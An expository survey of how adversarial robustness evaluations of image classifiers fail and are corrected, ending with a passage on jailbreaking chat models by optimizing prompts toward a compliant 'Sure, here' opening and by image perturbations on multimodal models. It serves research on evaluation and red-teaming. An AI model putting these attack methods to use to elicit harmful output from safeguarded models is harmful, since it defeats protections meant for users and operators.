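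Random noise gave a more surprising misleading result on a classifier that samples random numbers each time it runs. Its accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50% after a few thousand random changes per image, but the noise had little to do with the drop. The classifier also got unaltered digits wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone who submitted the same image often enough would eventually see an error.

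Accuracy can rise with ε for a reason unrelated to gradients if the attack leaves out part of the system. Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned their altered blank bubbles, then ran the scans through a network that removes printing noise. ResNet-20 classified 96.2% of them correctly at 16/255 and 99.6% at 32/255. The attack hadn't accounted for the printer, the scanner or the noise removal, so a larger change to the digital image wouldn't necessarily cause more errors after these steps.

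The ballot classifiers also show that the unlimited attack can mislead in both directions. At 255/255, APGD with cross-entropy left 50.0% accuracy on a three-layer network and 45.3% on a 16-layer one, both impossible as true robust accuracies. But for ε up to 16/255, where the changes are hard to see, cross-entropy and the margin loss gave results within 0.3 points of each other, so the fault barely affected the scores that matter. On a transformer called Twins, both losses brought accuracy to 0% by 8/255, so the model passed the check, but at 4/255 cross-entropy left 24.3% accuracy and the margin loss only 1.1%.

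An evaluator can sometimes spot an impossible claim without running any attack. One paper reported that its defense kept over 75% accuracy on digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues fooled the defense by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as it takes to fool an undefended network.

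### Six indicators of attack failure

These checks compare finished attacks. Pintor and colleagues instead look for problems within a single attack, using six indicators that a program can compute.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero for every pixel, or computing it causes an error. | Use BPDA, or bypass the unstable operation. |
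| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs by 10% or more on average. | Average over random points or random runs (EoT). |
| Silent success | The last image doesn't fool the model, but an earlier one did. | Return the best image of the run. |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps contribute at least 1% of the loss's total improvement. | Take more steps or change their size. |
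| Transfer failure | The image fools the stand-in model used for the attack but not the real one. | Adapt the loss and the stand-in to the whole defense. |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change. | Change the loss to avoid the dead end. |

Suppose the best loss so far improves by 4 over a whole run, and 0.2 of this comes in the last ten steps. Those steps account for 5% of the improvement, so the attack is incomplete and needs more steps.

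Pintor and colleagues test for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten images before the main attack, because either fault would make a full run pointless. After the run, they check for silent successes, incomplete optimization and transfer failures, fix any faults they find, and attack the affected images again. If the attack still fails and no other indicator has triggered, they try it on ten images with no limit on perturbation size.

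They applied this procedure to seven defenses with 100 test images each. The table compares the original attacks with APGD and with the repaired attacks. For JPEG compression, the original attack and both APGD attacks used a stand-in model without the compression.

| Defense | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% | Use logits instead of probabilities |
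| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% | Average gradients, keep the best image, take more steps |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% | Average gradients, keep the best image, take more steps |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Take 100 steps instead of 10 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% | Take 100 steps instead of 50, normalize the gradient |
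| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% | Use BPDA and aim for confident errors |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% | Take more steps, avoid the rejection class |

As a control, Pintor and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps on an undefended network and on an adversarially trained one. Accuracy under attack was 0% for the first and 48% for the second, and no indicator triggered on either.

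Cross-entropy did far better than DLR against two of these defenses, Turning a Weakness into a Strength and deep neural rejection, which both try to detect and reject altered images. Deep neural rejection gives all classes nearly the same score when an image is unlike the training data, which makes DLR's denominator tiny and the loss useless. An evaluator who had switched from cross-entropy to DLR because of the earlier failures would have overestimated the robustness of these defenses by 65 and 18 points, respectively.

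On k-winners-take-all, two indicators still triggered after the repairs, a sign that the measured robust accuracy of 9% was too high. The 20,000-sample attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of similar networks to almost zero, which supports this reading.

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six more recent defenses, five of them from RobustBench. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, because unconstrained attacks failed on at least two of the ten images for every defense. That seems too strong, since the ballot networks show that an attack can fail without a limit on the perturbation and still give nearly the right robust accuracy at a small ε. The number of failures is also a poor guide to the size of the error. MMA had the fewest, two in ten, but AutoAttack lowers its accuracy from about 47% to about 40%. For the four defenses with the most imbalanced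 gradients, PGD succeeded on every image once the limit was effectively gone, so this indicator would probably have missed them.

### A missing sign

Tramèr and colleagues also examined *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, the detector by Hu and colleagues in the table above. It rejects an image if random noise changes the network's probabilities too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the answer. In the original evaluation at ε = 0.1, PGD succeeded over 32% of the time with the margin loss but 8.5% with cross-entropy.

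Tramèr and colleagues read the code and traced this large gap, which looks like the result of masked gradients, to a version of PGD that did not take the sign of the gradient. Each pixel therefore moved in proportion to its gradient, and the size of the cross-entropy gradient can fall from around 1 when the network is undecided to 10⁻⁵ or less when it is confident. The gradient of the margin loss rarely varies by more than a factor of ten.

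With a step size of 0.01 and a gradient entry of 10⁻⁵, an attack that doesn't take the sign of the gradient moves the pixel by 10⁻⁷ per step. It needs a million steps to reach the edge of the pixel's range at ε = 0.1, whereas an attack that uses the sign needs ten. The gradient points in a useful direction, but the attack without the sign moves too slowly to benefit from it.

Hu and colleagues told the team that they had deliberately left out the sign. The omission also affected the defense itself, which counts steps of the same unsigned attack to judge how far an image is from the decision boundary. A small gradient raises the count even if the boundary is close. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the sign.

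The defense still failed against a corrected attack. Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary PGD to find an altered image that the network misclassified with high confidence. They then searched along the straight line between this image and the original for a point that withstood noise but was close enough to the boundary to pass the second test. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

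### Nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5

Verma and Swami's defense trains several networks that each output a number between 0 and 1 for an image. Every class has its own code of zeros and ones, and the defense picks the class whose code is closest to the outputs. Accuracy under attack was nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. Verma and Swami noted that accuracy fell quickly as ε grew and called this "crucial evidence" of real robustness.

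Accuracy should have fallen further. A change of 0.5 per pixel can turn every image the same gray, so no classifier can get more than 10% right on a test set with ten equally common classes. The 30 points above that limit had to come from the attack's failures.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a chain of operations at the end of the model. The code squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm and applied the softmax, and the cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. Rounding errors spoiled the gradient. For the attack, they removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss. At ε = 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes, restarted the attack five times and counted a success at any step.

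### Telling faulty code from masked gradients

Both original evaluations used a cross-entropy attack that was much too weak, and a margin loss did better in both. Hu and colleagues' network had usable gradients, which a standard PGD attack could have followed, but Verma and Swami's model produced bad gradients, so standard PGD with cross-entropy would probably have failed on it too.

One check is to run a well-tested implementation on the same model, with the same loss and bound. If it succeeds where the original attack failed, the original code or its settings were wrong. Carlini and colleagues also recommend the reverse test, which runs the suspect code on an undefended model or on a defense that others have already broken. If the attack fails there too, the defense did not cause the failure. The planted-example test works similarly but keeps most of the defended network. The choice of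 model matters because PGD without the sign might still do well on a network with low confidence, where the gradients are large, and the mistake would go unnoticed.

If the code works elsewhere, Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the components that are supposed to provide robustness and attacking what remains. For a randomized defense, they suggest fixing the random numbers to a single value. If the attack still fails, it probably has a bug. If it now succeeds, the evaluator can use it as a starting point while gradually restoring the randomness.

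A model can have masked gradients while the attack code is also faulty. On k-winners-take-all, the gradients were too noisy to follow, and the original PGD also threw away images that had already fooled the network. Fixing only one problem would have left the measured accuracy too high. Bugs can also exaggerate an attack's success if nobody checks the altered images.

An attack can also fail because it optimizes the wrong objective, even when its code and gradients are sound. Tramèr and colleagues found this in a defense that gives each class its own detector and accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted class gives it a high enough score. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors, even if that detector was not the one for the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the defense to hold, since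 its evaluation looked careful and the gradients seemed fine. When they targeted one class at a time and raised only that class's detector score, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

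## Two defenses that passed AutoAttack and failed adaptive attacks

AutoAttack avoids many of these mistakes because its code is widely tested and users don't have to choose its settings. But because those settings are fixed, it runs the same search on every network. Researchers design an adaptive attack for a particular defense after studying how it works, so the attack can bypass whatever part of the defense misleads the search. Two papers from 2024 describe image classifiers with near-record scores under AutoAttack, but adaptive attacks showed that most of the images AutoAttack had counted as robust were vulnerable. In one of the two cases, the adaptive attack itself had a serious bug.

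### Noisy copies, many layers and a vote

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defense meant to make a classifier robust without adversarial training. The defense processes a CIFAR image in four steps.

1. Make versions of the image that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, and enlarge the small ones to the original size.
2. Add random noise to each version, shift it by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and color. Stack the four versions into one input with 12 color channels instead of three.
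3. Run a network on this input. At each layer, a small linear classifier makes its own prediction from that layer's output.
4. Combine the layers' predictions with a voting rule called CrossMax.

The shifts imitate the small involuntary movements of the human eye. The noise is large compared with the change an attacker may make. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one part and 0.2 in another, while the attacker's limit, ε = 8/255, is about 0.03.

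The idea of letting layers vote came from an experiment on a 152-layer network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered images until the network's final answer was wrong, then read predictions from its intermediate layers. Most of these predictions were still correct, and the attacker's class gained probability only in the last few layers. When they attacked an early or middle layer instead, the attack again mostly affected nearby layers. An attack on one layer therefore doesn't automatically fool the rest, but an attacker who targets all the layers at once might still fool most of them with a single altered image.

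CrossMax is meant to stop one overconfident layer from determining the prediction. The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. For each class, it then subtracts the highest value that any layer now gives that class. The class's score is the median of the resulting values across layers, or the third-highest value when the layers differ in quality. CrossMax predicts the class with the highest score.

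In this made-up example, the image shows a dog, and an attacker has made layer C predict "car" with high confidence. Each cell lists the values for dog, car and cat.

| Layer | Logits | After the first subtraction | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, 0 |
| B | 4, 3, −1 | 0, −1, −5 | 0, −1, −1 |
| C | 0, 20, 1 | −20, 0, −19 | −20, 0, −15 |

Averaging the logits would give car the highest score, 8.3 against 3 for dog. The CrossMax medians are 0 for dog, −1 for car and −1 for cat, so the classifier still predicts "dog."

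### How the vote and the noise mask the gradient

An attacker could win this vote by fooling layer A as well. If A's logit for car rises from 2 to 5.5, the medians become −0.5 for dog, 0 for car and −0.5 for cat. But the gradient doesn't reveal this, because car's score comes from layer B. Raising A's logit from 2 to 4 has no effect on the result, so the slope there is zero.

With dozens of layers, the one that supplies the deciding value changes as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as an advantage and compared it to a game of cat and mouse. For PGD, it means the gradient keeps changing direction and leaves out most of the layers the attacker needs to fool. The random noise adds to the problem because each pass through the network uses a new draw, which changes the gradient and possibly the deciding layer. The vote and the noise therefore mask the gradients whether or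 not the layers are hard to fool.

### Evidence that looked convincing

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their models with the version of AutoAttack for randomized networks, which averages 20 gradients at each step. Their best model without adversarial training combined three copies of the whole defense. It kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, while the best entries on the RobustBench leaderboard had 73.7% and 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised the scores to 78.1% and 51.3%. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 images, so chance could move them by about four points either way.

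Another of their results suggests that the attack stopped too early. They measure accuracy under attack by feeding the altered images back into the network. An 18-layer version that they had trained from scratch had a clean accuracy of 76.9%. Only 44.5% of 1,024 images survived both attacks during the search, but the network classified 64.1% correctly when the altered images were fed back in. So the attack removed about 32 points of accuracy, and fresh noise restored about 20 of them. It is fair to count only errors that recur, but the attack should then have looked for images that fool the network under most draws of the noise, rather than stopping at images that fooled it under one.

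Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought that CrossMax was very unlikely to be masking gradients, and cited tests in which they reordered or removed its two subtractions. With ten separate networks at ε = 4/255, accuracy under attack was 22% with both subtractions in the usual order, 0% in the reverse order, and at most 4% with one or neither. The order therefore affects how well the attack works, but these tests can't show why, because a rule that masks gradients would also raise accuracy under the gradient-based attacks they used.

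The gradients seemed to offer better evidence. Changes that fool an ordinary network usually look like noise, while changes that fooled this defense resembled the attacker's target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret.

However, their paper also reports getting recognizable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by building the change as a sum of patterns at several resolutions. Those models had no special robustness, so the recognizable shapes can come from mixing resolutions, which the defense does in every input.

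### The re-evaluation

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported that the defense was not robust. They attacked a demonstration version that Fort had made public, so their AutoAttack score differs from the 71.9% above. The table gives the corrected figures from 2025 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
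| Transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Expectation over transformation (EoT) | 27.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% |
| Best of two teams' attacks | 10.9% |

At least 82% of the images that survived AutoAttack were therefore vulnerable.

An earlier warning came from the planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues, in which a standard attack found the planted adversarial example only 60% of the time, far below the 95% needed to pass. Plots of the loss around test images also pointed to masked gradients.

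Simply running PGD for longer lowered accuracy by almost eight points. On a randomized network, extra steps extend the search, but each one also draws new noise, so a long run of small steps partly averages the noise out.

The transfer attack gave the largest single drop. The attacker makes a copy of the defense with the same weights but without CrossMax, attacks the copy, and tests the altered images on the complete defense. Every layer of the copy can contribute to the gradient, which steers the attack toward images that fool all of them. Because the complete defense uses the same layers, an image that fools most of them in the copy will often change the outcome of the CrossMax vote too. This makes the copy a much better stand-in than a separately trained network.

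EoT deals with the noise. If r stands for one random draw and f(x, r) for the network's output with that draw, the attack follows

(1/m) Σ_i ∇_x L(f(x, r_i), y)

which is the average gradient over m draws at the same image. Suppose that the true average slope at some pixel is 1, but the slopes from single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. If the scatter follows a bell curve, one draw gives the right sign only 58% of the time. An average of 20 draws gives it 81% of the time and an average of 100 draws 98% of the time. The cost grows in proportion to m, so the attack with 100 draws needs 100 times as much computation per step. Averaging probably also helps with CrossMax, because different draws make different layers decide the vote and the average then includes more of them.

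None of these techniques was new in 2024. Athalye and colleagues had used EoT in 2018, and attacking a simplified copy follows the advice of Carlini and colleagues to remove the parts that supposedly provide robustness. The attackers had to work out which parts of this defense were misleading the search and how much averaging to use, which a fixed test doesn't do.

### An attack that exceeded its bound

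The first version of the re-evaluation gave even lower accuracies, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, but these figures were wrong. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output. The code kept every pixel within 8/255 of its value at the start of the round instead of its value in the original image, so the total change could exceed 8/255.

A pixel with a brightness of 60 out of 255 could therefore rise to 68 in the first round, 76 in the second and 220 by the twentieth. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and found that the largest change after each of the first four rounds was 8/255, then about 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255. The limit reached 160/255 after 20 rounds. From round 16 on, it was above half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any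 image uniform gray.

The usual consistency checks are designed to detect attacks that are too weak, so they could not reveal this bug, which made the attack too strong. The attack also grew stronger with each round, as a correctly implemented attack should, and a very low accuracy was plausible for a defense with masked gradients.

A separate implementation that tracked the size of the change gave inconsistent results, so Fort examined the attackers' code and found the error. The first author, Jie Zhang, agreed with the diagnosis on December 10, 2024, and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later.

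The correction raised the measured accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and about 14% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack had still overestimated robustness on CIFAR-10 by at least 50 points, so the conclusion about the original evaluation did not change. The true robust accuracy could even be below 4%, but the first report provided no evidence for that, because a misclassified image outside the bound doesn't show whether an attack can succeed inside it.

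Fort argued that the defense still had meaningful robustness. A stronger version, which used all 54 layer outputs of a 152-layer network, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under an adaptive attack that stayed within the bound. Fort called this figure preliminary, and it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported 46.3% under AutoAttack for a single 152-layer model of this kind.

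Fort also questioned whether all the successful attacks should count. At a lecture in November 2024, the audience saw two altered images and a short list of possible classes. Most people chose the same wrong class as the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. But two selected images don't show how often this happens. Even the 10% rate that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for a very robust network would explain only a small part of the fall from 61.8% to 10.9%.

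### Saving the images and checking them separately

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues recommend splitting an evaluation into two scripts. The first runs the attack and saves the altered images. The second loads them and measures everything again, without relying on the attack code's reported results. For an ℓ∞ test, the second script needs to do the following.

1. Load the original images from the dataset, not from the attack's output.
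2. Subtract each original from its altered version, and confirm that no pixel differs by more than ε, apart from a tiny rounding tolerance.
3. Confirm that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
4. Load a fresh copy of the complete defense, run it on the saved images and count the errors. If the defense is random, run it several times.

The second check would have caught the bug in the 20-round attack as soon as the second round finished. The fresh copy in the last step also guards against attacks that change the network while they run, as one did in Sarkar and colleagues' evaluation. These checks take far less computation than the attack.

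Saved images also let other researchers verify a result without the attack code. Someone who disputes a reported break can check the size of the changes in minutes.

### A front end that barely changes the image

The second case comes from *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, in which Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built classifiers that resisted gradient-based attacks almost completely, even though every operation in them is differentiable. The effect requires neither noise nor an unusual vote. They presented the result as a study of gradient masking and AutoAttack, not as a new defense.

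1. Take a trained classifier, called the backbone, and freeze its weights.
2. Put a small convolutional network in front of it. Boytsov and colleagues used DnCNN, which other researchers had designed to remove noise from photographs. It has a skip connection, which carries the image past the convolutional layers so that they only need to compute a correction.
3. Train the front end on PGD images, with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶ and for at most one epoch. Ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR takes dozens of epochs.

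After so little training, the front end returns its input almost unchanged, and the classifier keeps its clean accuracy. The recipe worked every time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with several kinds of backbone.

The masking is surprising because engineers normally add skip connections to help gradients pass through a network. When Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients during PGD, they found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10% to 30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01. This rules out the underflow that makes an overconfident network's gradient vanish. Some entries were one or two orders of magnitude more extreme than in an ordinary network, but they did not find the exact mechanism behind the masking.

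A function of one number shows that such masking is possible. Take

f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(3000x)

The function f never changes x by more than 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. But its slope is 1 + 3cos(3000x), which varies between −2 and 4 and is negative at about 39% of points. An attack that computes gradients through f multiplies the backbone's gradient by this slope, so at those points it moves the pixel in the wrong direction. A real front end is far more complicated, but it can also change the image only slightly while changing the gradient a lot.

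Because the backbone receives almost the original image, the attacker can also get around the front end by ignoring it when computing gradients. Boytsov and colleagues did this in two ways. They ran PGD with BPDA, using the backbone's gradient in place of the whole model's, and they ran APGD on the backbone alone, then tested the altered images on the whole model.

### Why a random ensemble defeats black-box attacks

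Andriushchenko and colleagues describe Square Attack as unaffected by gradient masking because it uses no gradients. It fooled single networks with a front end. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such networks into an ensemble that picks one at random for each prediction or gradient computation. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer backbone without adversarial training. They used 500 images, so most of the figures are uncertain by a few points.

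| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain network | 91% | 0% | 1% | not run |
| One network with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three plain networks, random choice | 92% | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Three networks with front ends, random choice | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD, and the random choice stops Square Attack. Neither component stops both attacks alone, but together they do. BPDA still reduces accuracy to almost zero, so neither component provides real robustness.

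Square Attack fails on the ensemble because differences between the networks hide the small improvements that its random search depends on. The attack keeps a change only if the correct class's measured lead shrinks. Suppose the lead is 5 in the first network, 4 in the second and 3 in the third, and a useful change reduces each lead by 0.1. If the attack measures the unaltered image on the third network, it records a lead of 3. If it then tries the useful change on the first network, it measures 4.9 and rejects the change. When the networks are used in the opposite order, the attack can accept a harmful change.

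A version of PGD that estimates the gradient from changes in the loss had the same difficulty. It left accuracy at 5% on one network with a front end and at 64% on the random ensemble.

PGD worked on the three plain networks without averaging, which Boytsov and colleagues had not expected. They found that networks of the same design share many adversarial examples, so it hardly matters which one supplies the gradient. To test a harder case, they built random ensembles from three different designs, all with adversarial training and no front end. PGD left these ensembles with 64% to 67% accuracy, although the member networks averaged only 30% to 52% when attacked separately. AutoAttack with EoT left only 29% to 47%, slightly below the members' averages. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, a 2022 study, had also found that common PGD-based attacks fall short on random ensembles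 and that an adaptive attack succeeds.

EoT works against a defense that chooses randomly between networks with useful gradients. It doesn't help when each network consistently masks its gradients, because the average of misleading directions can still be misleading.

### 90.8% under AutoAttack, 18.2% under transfer

Boytsov and colleagues also put front ends on adversarially trained backbones, which made the false robustness even larger. The next table compares backbones trained with three values of ε, all attacked on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack includes Square Attack and, for the ensembles, EoT. The transfer attack is the adaptive one that targets the backbone without its front end.

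| Training ε | One network, gradient attacks only | One network, AutoAttack | One network, transfer | Ensemble, AutoAttack | Ensemble, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

In the first row, at least 80% of the images that the ensemble got right under AutoAttack were vulnerable. FAB, which some researchers had considered resistant to gradient masking, didn't lower accuracy any further for single networks after the two APGD attacks.

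AutoAttack also ranked the ensembles in the wrong order. It put the ensemble with the weakest adversarial training first and the one with the strongest last, while the transfer attack gave the reverse order. A developer who relied on AutoAttack to choose an ensemble would have picked the most vulnerable one. AutoAttack ranked the single networks correctly because Square Attack had removed much of their false robustness.

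The best random ensembles used ordinary backbones without adversarial training, yet under AutoAttack they kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet. The best leaderboard entries in the comparison had 71.1%, 42.7% and 59.6%. Under BPDA, the ensembles kept 5% or less.

The single networks did show several classic signs of masking. Square Attack and the version of PGD that estimates gradients both beat the gradient-based attacks by a wide margin. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the estimated version is weaker than standard PGD, and it left 53% accuracy on one such network where standard PGD left 42%. When Boytsov and colleagues raised ε to 1, which lets an attacker replace the whole image, accuracy on the front-end models still didn't reach zero.

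### What AutoAttack had warned about

AutoAttack's developers had anticipated part of this, and in September 2021 they added automatic checks for models that the standard version may not test properly, according to project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. On the first single network in the table above, Square Attack lowered accuracy by a further 51 points. A further drop of 0.2 points is enough to trigger a warning, so an evaluator would have had a clear reason to test further.

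For randomized models, AutoAttack prints a different warning and suggests its randomized version. Boytsov and colleagues say this warning is easy to miss and that they had used AutoAttack on randomized models without knowing it could fail. A model can also be random by accident, such as when someone forgets to switch off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables neurons.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan did use the recommended version of AutoAttack, but it contains only the two APGD attacks with EoT. Without Square Attack, it can't produce a warning that a black-box attack has done better. They had run the standard four attacks during development, and most of the accuracy loss came from APGD. This is weak reassurance for a randomized network, because the randomness also hampers Square Attack.

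RobustBench's rule against randomness would have excluded both *Ensemble everything everywhere* and the random ensembles from the leaderboard their designers compared them with. A single network with a front end appears to meet all the entry conditions, so in that case the Square Attack warning was the main protection.

Both cases are consistent with Croce and Hein's general claim, which was only that AutoAttack should be a minimal test. But they also wrote that it was suitable for evaluating randomized defenses, based on the nine settings they had tried. The ensembles of different designs support this claim for networks with usable gradients, but the front-end ensemble that kept 90.8% accuracy is a counterexample.

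## Language models: cross-entropy on a target reply

The tests so far used classifiers that give each image one label. Researchers attack chat models with the same loss, but a chat model answers in free text, and there is no stored label to identify errors. The attack therefore tries to make the model start its reply with a fixed opening that complies with a harmful request. A person or a program then checks the full answer to determine whether the attack succeeded.

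### The loss on a fixed opening

A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In effect, the model is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes that runs once for each token of the reply.

The evaluator picks a target, often a phrase that begins "Sure, here" and restates the request. If x is the prompt and t_1 to t_n are the target's tokens, the loss is

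L(x) = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(t_i | x, t_1, …, t_(i−1))

The attack edits part of the prompt to lower this loss. (The image attacks raised the loss because they pushed the model away from the correct class. This one pulls the model toward a chosen answer.)

Each probability in the formula assumes that the model has already written the earlier target tokens. Feeding the model the target in this way is called teacher forcing. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that one pass through the model gives all n probabilities, while scoring a complete reply would take a pass for every token.

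A model can draw each token at random according to its probability, or it can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding). Suppose the target has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. The mean loss is −log 0.9, or 0.105, and the chance of drawing the whole target at random is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The table adds two cases with the same mean loss.

| Target tokens | Mean loss | Chance of the opening with random draws | With greedy decoding |
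|---|---|---|---|
| 10, each at 0.9 | 0.105 | 35% | Always |
| 10, the first at 0.35 and the rest near 1 | 0.105 | 35% | Never, if another first token has 0.65 |
| 20, each at 0.9 | 0.105 | 12% | Always |

The mean loss alone doesn't determine whether the model produces the opening of the target reply, just as a cross-entropy between log 2 and log K doesn't determine whether an image classifier is wrong.

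### Low loss without harm, high loss without safety

The loss does not measure the rest of the reply, even if the opening appears. Carlini and colleagues found that models that began with harmful text generally continued with it, but Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that a model can also "recover" and finish safely. Carlini and colleagues also saw a few such cases. They counted a reply as toxic if it contained a chosen word, and one model produced the word, then wrote that it was joking and offered polite help.

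A high loss may only mean that a model words its replies differently from the target. Beyer and colleagues asked for a blog post about a software library and measured the loss of a "Sure, here's" reply on 25 models. The losses varied widely, although no model had a reason to refuse. Several models with extra safety training had extremely high losses, probably because their training had used similar phrases.

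Training against the target phrases can mislead an evaluator, much as training on FGSM images can. R2D2, a model trained against one target-based attack, also resisted others that used the same targets, but it remained vulnerable to an attack that didn't rely on them.

Small coding choices also affect the attack's success rate. Llama 2 starts every reply with an invisible whitespace token. When Beyer and colleagues left this token out of the target, the success rate after 250 steps was 63% instead of 91%. On a later Llama model, the rate varied between 71% and 85% across reasonable choices of message format, numerical precision and token filter.

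### Searching without small steps or a bound

PGD can brighten a pixel slightly and measure the gradient again, but tokens are discrete, so the search has to swap whole tokens. The gradient predicts the effect of a swap poorly, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to fill 20 positions.

Attacks on language models also have no agreed counterpart to ε. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always allow any input. This makes it hard to say which successes count. For example, if a prompt contains a harmful sentence and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness.

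Text attacks have no bound to remove, so evaluators also can't test an attack by removing the bound and checking that it always succeeds. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated text attacks typically succeeded well under 100% of the time, even on undefended models. People attacking by hand did better. A failed attack on a chat model in those years was therefore weak evidence of safety.

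### Solutions that brute force had found

Carlini and colleagues had measured this weakness in 2023. Two text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training. This could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were poor, so the team built tests with known answers on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. These tests leave the model unchanged, unlike the planted examples for image classifiers.

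1. Take a piece of text, such as "Barack", and put many different token sequences in front of it. Try every sequence of the chosen length, or a random million if there are too many.
2. Record the token that the model produces next each time. It is nearly always "Obama", but after "The first name [" it may be a closing bracket.
3. Make a rare token of this kind the target. At least one sequence is now known to produce it.
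4. Run the attack over the same set of sequences and check whether it finds any solution.

The targets were harmless, since the test concerns only the quality of the search. The team also let the attacks use extra tokens. The table shows the share of tests the attacks solved.

| Tokens the attack may use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
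| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% because the tests use solutions it found. The tests are hard, with targets that appear about once in a million tries, and an attack might do better on a real request with more solutions. But if an attack misses 89% of known solutions, its failure to find one can't support a claim that none exist.

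Carlini and colleagues found further evidence in a second experiment, which attacked chat models that also accept images. They used PGD on the image to lower the same target loss and succeeded every time, so the underlying language models could clearly produce the unwanted text. This doesn't prove that a text prompt could have the same effect, because an image can put a model into states that no sequence of tokens reaches. The team only conjectured that stronger text attacks might succeed. Attackers who adapted their methods to particular published defenses have since shown that many reported success rates near zero were too low.

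### When success depends on a judge

With chat models, unlike with image classifiers, an attack's successes are in doubt as well as its failures, because counting a success depends on a judge, usually another language model or a set of keyword rules.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the judge from the "oracle", the criterion that the evaluator really cares about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks a policy. Let α be the true success rate of an attack. If the judge recognizes a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, the expected measured rate is

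TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 would fit these figures on the first system, as would 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The second system looks less safe only because the judge errs differently on its replies.

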